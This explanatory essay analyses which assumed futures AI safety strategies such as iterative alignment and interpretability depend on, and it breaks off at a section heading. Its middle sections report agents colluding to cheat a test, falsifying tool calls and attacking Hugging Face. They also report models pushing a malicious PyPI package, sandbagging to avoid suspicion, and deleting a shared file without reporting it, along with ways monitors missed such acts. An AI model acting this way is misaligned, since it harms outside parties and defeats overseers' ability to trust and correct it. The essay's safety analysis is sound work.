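# Which AI futures rival safety strategies bet on

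## How a safety strategy comes to depend on one kind of future

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale. It mainly concerns large language models and the software agents that companies build from them. These systems already write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and the leading companies intend to build successors that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how that might happen, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Some researchers fear that such systems could also cause a catastrophe, either by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by giving somebody the means to do enormous damage.

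Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. This is difficult because developers train a large model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well, instead of specifying its aims directly. They then have to guess from its behaviour what it will do in situations that the training never covered.

A safety strategy is any course of action people take to lower the chance of catastrophe from AI. Examples include alignment research, company rules about when to stop training, laws, treaties and programmes to harden the world's computers against attack. A worldwide ban on building the most capable systems would also count, even if nobody ever learned how to align them.

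Few safety strategies work equally well in every future. A treaty does little if the main powers refuse to sign it, and ten years of theoretical research is no help if dangerous systems arrive in two. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, says that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but a real one will more likely work in some and fail in others. It uses the term "strategic parameters", borrowed from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, for the features of the world that determine whether a strategy works. According to Maas, people who disagree about strategy often do so because they disagree about these features.

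### Six conditions

Lists of such features vary widely in length. One by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, has 14 variables with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Convergence Analysis says the combinations can be worked through by hand for up to around four to six variables. Six conditions cover most of the differences between the main strategies.

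1. How hard alignment is. Some researchers expect developers to find and repair bad behaviour much as they repair other faults, while others expect a sufficiently capable system to behave well under test and differently once it has real power.

2. How much time remains before AI can replace the best human experts. Forecasts run from 2027 to the middle of the century.

3. Whether dangers appear gradually and visibly, or suddenly. The argument is largely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems: many people in the field expect a sudden leap from it, and Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical.

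4. Whether companies and states can coordinate. Each gains by pressing on while its rivals hold back, and people disagree about whether a shared fear of the outcome, with some means of checking on one another, could outweigh that.

5. Whether defence can keep up with attack. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner to mend it or an intruder to exploit it, and which side gains more is an open question.

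6. Whether today's kind of AI, the large neural network that learns from data, is the kind that matters. Such systems now outdo people at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes, but some researchers still expect the decisive systems to work on other principles.

Visibility is already a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, agreed with the developer Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So a developer and a well-informed outsider could look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also from METR,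 add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### How much time remains

Some of the confusion arises because forecasters are predicting when different events will happen. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human research team without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

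In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so on their view, having little time and the difficulty of alignment make each other worse.

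The group's dates moved a good deal during the year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed, and the forecasters name it as the biggest single reason for their change of mind.

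A small METR team spent 11 weeks on that assessment, reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive of their own forecasting models.

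They mostly extrapolate from there. If the recent pace continues in a straight line, with no further boost from automation, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI now does gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, has a median arrival date of February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look because they all rely on one company's numbers.

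Those numbers are also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. One of his objections is that AI would need data to master fields outside AI research, and collecting it may take a long time however good the automated researchers are. METR did not study that step. Another is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but left open the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company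 whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, growing experimental compute at twice its usual level speeds up progress 1.24-fold with no change in how much the AI helps.

He also distrusts the staff's estimates of their own speed-up, which reached 12-fold in informal polls. He calculates that even a 7-fold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli infers from this a gain of about 1.3-fold.

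The objection about experimental computing weakens the claim that AI is now driving its own improvement, but not the claim that the pace is faster, and the straight-line extrapolation needs only the faster pace. The objection about other fields is more serious for the forecast of top-expert-dominating AI, which requires the step from automated research to everything else to be short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still gives a forecast close to the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

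A far later date comes from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, but the timing can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years.

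Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing between them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems that AI had found.

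The panel that gave the 2050 date made a similar but smaller error when it predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median answers of the three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament on existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

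There is evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. As Todd says, most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

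On balance, the record is stronger evidence against 2050 than against 2027. But most of it comes from tests with clear answers, and Tadepalli's doubt is about tasks without them.

### Favoured future, exposure and leverage

Because the future is so uncertain, it helps to separate how good a strategy is at its best from how likely it is to get the conditions it needs. A strategy's favoured future is the set of conditions under which it does most of its good. Its leverage is how much it changes the outcome within a given future. Its exposure is how much of its value disappears, or turns into harm, if the favoured future does not arrive.

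Here is an invented example. Strategy 1 cuts the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points in one future, which has a probability of 0.2, and does nothing in any other. Strategy 2 cuts it by 6 points everywhere. The expected reduction in risk is then:

Strategy 1: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6 points

Strategy 2: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 6 points

The two strategies are worth the same, but Strategy 1 has five times the leverage of Strategy 2 in its favoured future and loses all its value outside it, while Strategy 2 has no exposure. Suppose that Strategy 1 also adds 5 points of risk in the other futures, perhaps because it uses up time that people needed for something else. Its value falls to 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points, a third of what it was, even though its benefit in the favoured future is unchanged.

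The result also depends heavily on *p*, the probability of the favoured future. The harmful version of Strategy 1 is worth 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 35*p* − 5. This is zero when *p* is about 14%, and it is worth more than Strategy 2 only when *p* is above about 31%. A forecast that shifts as much as the AI Futures Project's did between August and November could easily reverse the ranking.

A safety strategy can depend on the crucial events in AI coming late or on their coming soon. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, and equally bad if it needs those events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Someone who abandons a ten-year research programme for a one-year emergency effort now depends on short timelines instead of long ones.

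### Why the conditions often go unstated

People usually write a plan as a path to success. Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for a description of how the world avoids catastrophe and the events that lead there. When a plan is written this way, the conditions it depends on tend to appear as steps, without an "if". For example, "The leading company uses its lead to test the model thoroughly" works only if one company is months ahead of its rivals and thorough testing would reveal the problem. "After the first serious accident, governments require licences" depends on an accident that is bad enough to notice but mild enough to survive.

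Listing the alternatives is also laborious. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 futures, and whether one condition is desirable can depend on the others. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and alignment to be easy rather than hard. If alignment is easy, this person may still prefer five years, because a longer wait would delay the benefits of AI without improving safety. Authors who describe only the path they hope for avoid this work, and they avoid acknowledging that each added condition lowers the chance that the whole plan holds. Readers have had to rely on the few published comparisons of plans.

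Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change a condition that another must treat as fixed. An engineer at an AI company can do little about the pace of the industry and will plan around it, while a diplomat negotiating a slowdown is trying to change it. The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 hold only if nobody succeeds in changing that pace.

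## Aligning each generation of models by trial and correction

The leading AI companies have mostly taken the pace of their industry as given and planned to make models safe as they go. Their main method is iterative alignment, in which they find and fix the alignment failures in each generation of models and apply the lessons to the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all practise some version of it.

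The cycle starts with training, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour such as lying or cheating. When a test finds a problem, researchers look for the cause and change the training, perhaps by removing tasks that rewarded cheating or adding tasks that reward honesty. The developer releases the corrected model and monitors it, and real use uncovers failures that the tests missed. The developer then starts work on a stronger model, and the cycle repeats. With each round, the models do more of the safety work, such as writing tests and reading records of other models' behaviour.

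### What the cycle needs

Engineers have made aircraft and power stations safer by learning from faults. Much the same method works for AI if several things are true of the world.

Trial and correction works only if failures appear while they are still harmless. When a chatbot flatters its users, developers can notice the flaw and correct it before it does much harm. But if a system behaves well until it can seize its developer's servers, the developer will discover the flaw too late to correct it.

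Fixes have to carry over to stronger models. If a correction works only because the current model isn't capable enough to get around it, the developer has only postponed the problem, but may think it is solved.

This strategy depends on models behaving well even when nobody is testing them. Every step of the cycle relies on observed behaviour, so a model that can tell a test from real use could pass through the whole cycle unchanged.

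Each round of trial and correction has to finish before the next jump in ability. Suppose a fault takes six months to find, understand and fix. If a new generation arrives every three months, two more generations will inherit the fault. If help from AI cuts the time between generations to six weeks, four more will inherit it.

Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, because weaker ones may not have the failures that matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues that this is why slowing AI development made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine. The argument also gives safety-minded companies a reason to keep building the most capable models, which critics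 say speeds up the race.

### The assumptions Google DeepMind wrote down

Unusually, Google DeepMind has published the assumptions behind its approach. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) weigh methods that might give general theoretical guarantees against rougher, more empirical ones that will be ready sooner. They mainly choose the empirical methods because of five beliefs about how AI will develop.

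| Assumption | What DeepMind concludes from it |
|---|---|
| Today's paradigm continues: frontier systems remain large neural networks that learn from data | Safety work can concentrate on methods that fit the present training process |
| There is no human ceiling on AI's abilities | Human overseers will not be enough, so AI must help with oversight |
| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers must be able to put safeguards in place at short notice |
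| Automated research may feed on itself and accelerate progress | AI may need to do more of the safety research, so that people still have time to react |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Researchers can test the approach on each generation and plan only a few steps ahead |

Iterative alignment depends most on the last of these assumptions, continuity. Shah and colleagues use the term to mean that general abilities will not leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They explicitly place no limit on the pace in calendar time, so the assumption could hold and the method still fail. Ability might rise smoothly with research effort, but if automation multiplied that effort many times over in a few months, developers would have no time to complete a round of trial and correction. DeepMind's answer, in the fourth row of the table, is for AI to take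 on more of the safety work too.

The approach also covers only systems up to about the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work. Within that range, DeepMind proposes a second line of defence in case alignment fails, which treats the model as an untrusted insider with restricted access and constant monitoring. A misaligned model that cannot get past these safeguards does limited harm, so the strategy depends less on alignment succeeding.

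### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI puts more weight on the release step, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that society would adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden arrival, and that real use teaches a developer things that no laboratory test would. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) shows that this strategy depends on continuous progress. OpenAI once expected AI to become dangerous at a single decisive moment, so it was very cautious with GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. It now regards the first human-level system as one point in a long series, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

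This argument has a gap, because developers can learn from public use only about the models they release. Companies run their strongest systems internally for weeks or months before release, and some are never released. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind the most serious failure of 2026 was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

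### Handing the research to the models

A natural extension of this method is to automate alignment research. If AI speeds up the building of stronger models, it might speed up alignment research by as much, so that alignment could keep up with capabilities.

AI's share of research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all AI research at the company, not only alignment. In an earlier experiment on judgement, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's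 choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

The plan is circular because developers need to have solved a good part of the alignment problem before they can rely on an AI assistant to help with it. They want its help because they do not yet know how to align more capable systems, but a misaligned assistant could give them a subtly flawed experiment or a reassuring summary of a worrying transcript.

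How much this matters depends on how well people can check the work. When an AI designs a monitor, researchers can plant examples of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches. It is much harder to check whether a new training method will make a model behave well where nobody can observe it, which is the kind of claim alignment most needs. The assistant does not have to be perfectly aligned. A model that is too weak to deceive its supervisors reliably could still be useful, as could a stronger one under the sort of controls DeepMind proposes. So the plan needs a period in which models are capable enough to speed up alignment research but not yet capable enough to subvert it.

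Nobody knows how long that period would last, and rapid recursive self-improvement would shorten it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain about whether alignment is solvable in that case. As models build their successors, rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they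 found.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated by creating directories in a shared software store, sending over 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution, and they worked together to find a general way of cheating. Within hours they could generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

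The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that the agents had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials.

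The history before July matters more for iterative alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such message, during a training run, to 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI also found in retrospect that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating instead of correcting it.

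OpenAI called the incident a warning shot and responded by quarantining the model, delaying its largest reinforcement-learning runs and putting much more computing power into monitoring what models write as they reason.

The investigators also faced the circularity of automated safety research, which uses AI models to study the safety of AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and could not read them all unaided. So they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to run agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the assistants lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had happened.

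### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems too. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases, all of which occurred in hacking exercises built by the same partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped after identifying them as real, although it continued in most reruns from the same points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside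 systems.

Anthropic at first described three of these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It revised this view after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercises.

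Anthropic found three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. Testing for misalignment before release had revealed none of them. The fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6, was the earliest. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only after three other models had done comparable things.

The later steps of the cycle went better. Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise and added similar tests to its pre-release checks. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models also did best on a test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had kept out of training, and adding more alignment tasks to training improved scores on that test. These are signs that the fix generalized.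 But 30% is high, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replica.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

Other cases make it hard to blame one careless company or one faulty exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that OpenAI's agents did so too. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder.

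### Models that aim at the grader

These incidents involved behaviour that people could see once they looked. A reward-seeking model, which has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, would be harder to correct because it acts just like an aligned model whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell an aligned model from a reward-seeker. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave both copies the same tasks. An aligned model should do what the leadership prefers in each case, while a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards. They trained these beliefs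 into the copies because a capable model that read them in its instructions might recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest, by convincing it that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to do what the grader was said to reward generally rose as training went on. In a separate experiment on an open OpenAI model,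 gpt-oss-120b, prior training in cheating raised the average shift towards the behaviour the grader was said to reward from 33 to 86 percentage points.

OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so the results do not describe a product anyone uses, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Reward-seeking is a problem for iterative alignment because a model may pass an alignment test by working out what the test rewards. If it fails and developers train against the failure, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. More varied training, the usual remedy, may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well everywhere. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that one of its Mythos models got hold of a test's answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect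 score would look suspicious.

### Whether the fixes last

Public cheating rates give some idea of how well developers are doing. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and reported nothing.

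OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for the older Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers but pays for the public ones itself.

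In these figures, some of the most capable models cheat least, and at Anthropic the rate fell from one version of Opus to the next. This is evidence against the fear that stronger models must cheat more. The gap between developers also suggests that how a company trains its models makes a large difference. But a low rate cannot rule out reward-seeking, since a model that is good at guessing what a grader wants should also do well on a test for cheating.

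Shallow fixes tend to shift bad behaviour elsewhere. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The sternest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut that to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more than before, and the cheating moved from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Instructions are a much weaker correction than retraining, so this is only indirect evidence about the cycle of trial and correction.

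Correction after the fact also seems to work badly when agents can see each other's work, as they increasingly do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as either accepted or rejected, and only the label differed. Nearly all copied the cheat when it was marked as accepted, and most copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. So a developer that catches one agent cheating may already be too late to stop the others.

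### Caught early, or coming back stronger

A defender of iterative alignment could fairly say that 2026 went about as the method predicts. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The failures came from models that were strong enough to be instructive but too weak to do lasting harm, and the method depends on failures appearing at that stage. Companies investigated the failures, published much of what they found and changed their training, and the next models did better.

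Anthropic offers as reassurance that its incidents were more severe instances of known failings and not a new kind, but this can also be read less encouragingly. OpenAI likewise traces its incident largely to reward hacking, or scoring well by unintended means, a problem researchers have known about for a decade. If developers have been correcting a fault for many generations of models and it returns in a form that lets models break into other companies, the fixes have not carried over well, whatever has happened to its average rate. Amodei takes this less encouraging view of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could be able to take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

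Both readings fit the falling rates, because how often a model misbehaves is separate from how much damage it can do. If the rate of serious misbehaviour falls by two thirds with each generation while the harm from each case grows tenfold, the expected harm more than triples. The encouraging reading is right only if correction lowers the rate faster than growing capability raises the harm per case, and nobody has measured whether it does.

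The slow discovery of these failures is harder to explain away. They came early enough to be survivable, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand its first clear signs, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its first incident. Such delays are tolerable when models change slowly, but much less so when a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR's October assessment suggests Anthropic was.

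On this evidence, trial and correction reduces faults that developers can see and reproduce, though with a lag. It works best if dangerous faults are of that kind and AI progress leaves time to fix them. In other futures, it loses these benefits and also adds risk. A company whose model passes every test will give it more access and let it do more of the safety research on the next model. If the model passed because it had learned what the tests reward, each round of correction will have made the problem harder to detect.

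## Strategies that need to read a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity instead of its outputs. They hope this will let them tell a reward-seeking model from an aligned one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but isn't reliable.

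### From raw numbers to an explanation

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word or piece of a word. Researchers begin by running text through the model and recording the activations, which is easy because the developer has access to every number. The activations are hard to understand, though, because a single number rarely stands for a single idea.

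The next step is to split the activations into features, patterns that each match something a person can recognise. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns from a huge dictionary. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

Researchers then trace how features combine. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers call a chain like this a circuit. Circuits are hard to find because a feature usually draws on a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A complete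 tracing can easily be too large for anyone to follow.

Finally, they test the account by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic once amplified Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model started bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A more recent method uses ordinary language instead of a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. They treat a description as good if the activation can be rebuilt accurately from it.

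They tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

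The accuracy of the reconstruction has a simple measure:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The tools in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40% of the variation was missing. The rhyme edit worked only about half the time. The descriptions usually got the theme right but included invented details, such as a particular king the text never mentioned.

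Even these figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because they measure activations at one layer and not behaviour. A hidden aim might account for very little of the variation in those activations and still determine what the model does at a critical moment.

### How much success each plan needs

Debugging is the least demanding use of these tools, because an explanation only has to suggest a cause that researchers can check in some other way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was "really" a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training examples in which the prompt was in English but the reply was still in the original language. Because they could check the data directly,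 errors in the descriptions did no harm. Trial-and-correction alignment can already use this kind of help.

An audit demands more of the tool, because it has to catch a fair share of bad aims that nobody has yet seen in the model's behaviour. Amodei wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would repeat the scan after each attempt to fix the model. The essay's main evidence is an exercise in which a red team planted an alignment fault in a model and several blue teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

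Showing that a model has no hidden aims is much harder, since one overlooked mechanism can make the conclusion wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, comes closest to planning for this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the group wants to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. This could work without any observed examples of the catastrophe, but it would need a faithful account of nearly everything in the model that matters.

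Amodei's plan falls between an audit and a guarantee, and its tools may arrive after the AI they are meant to check. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei would bet on a mature "MRI for AI" taking 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 to 2035, but expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei proposes more research, along with export controls on chips. The controls might give the United States a lead of one or two years, and it could use some of that time for interpretability. If China and the United States reach this level of AI at the same time, Amodei thinks any slowdown will be essentially impossible. So the plan depends on a US lead as well as on science, even in the "medium-hard" futures for which Anthropic mainly intended interpretability.

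### Whether the methods can catch up

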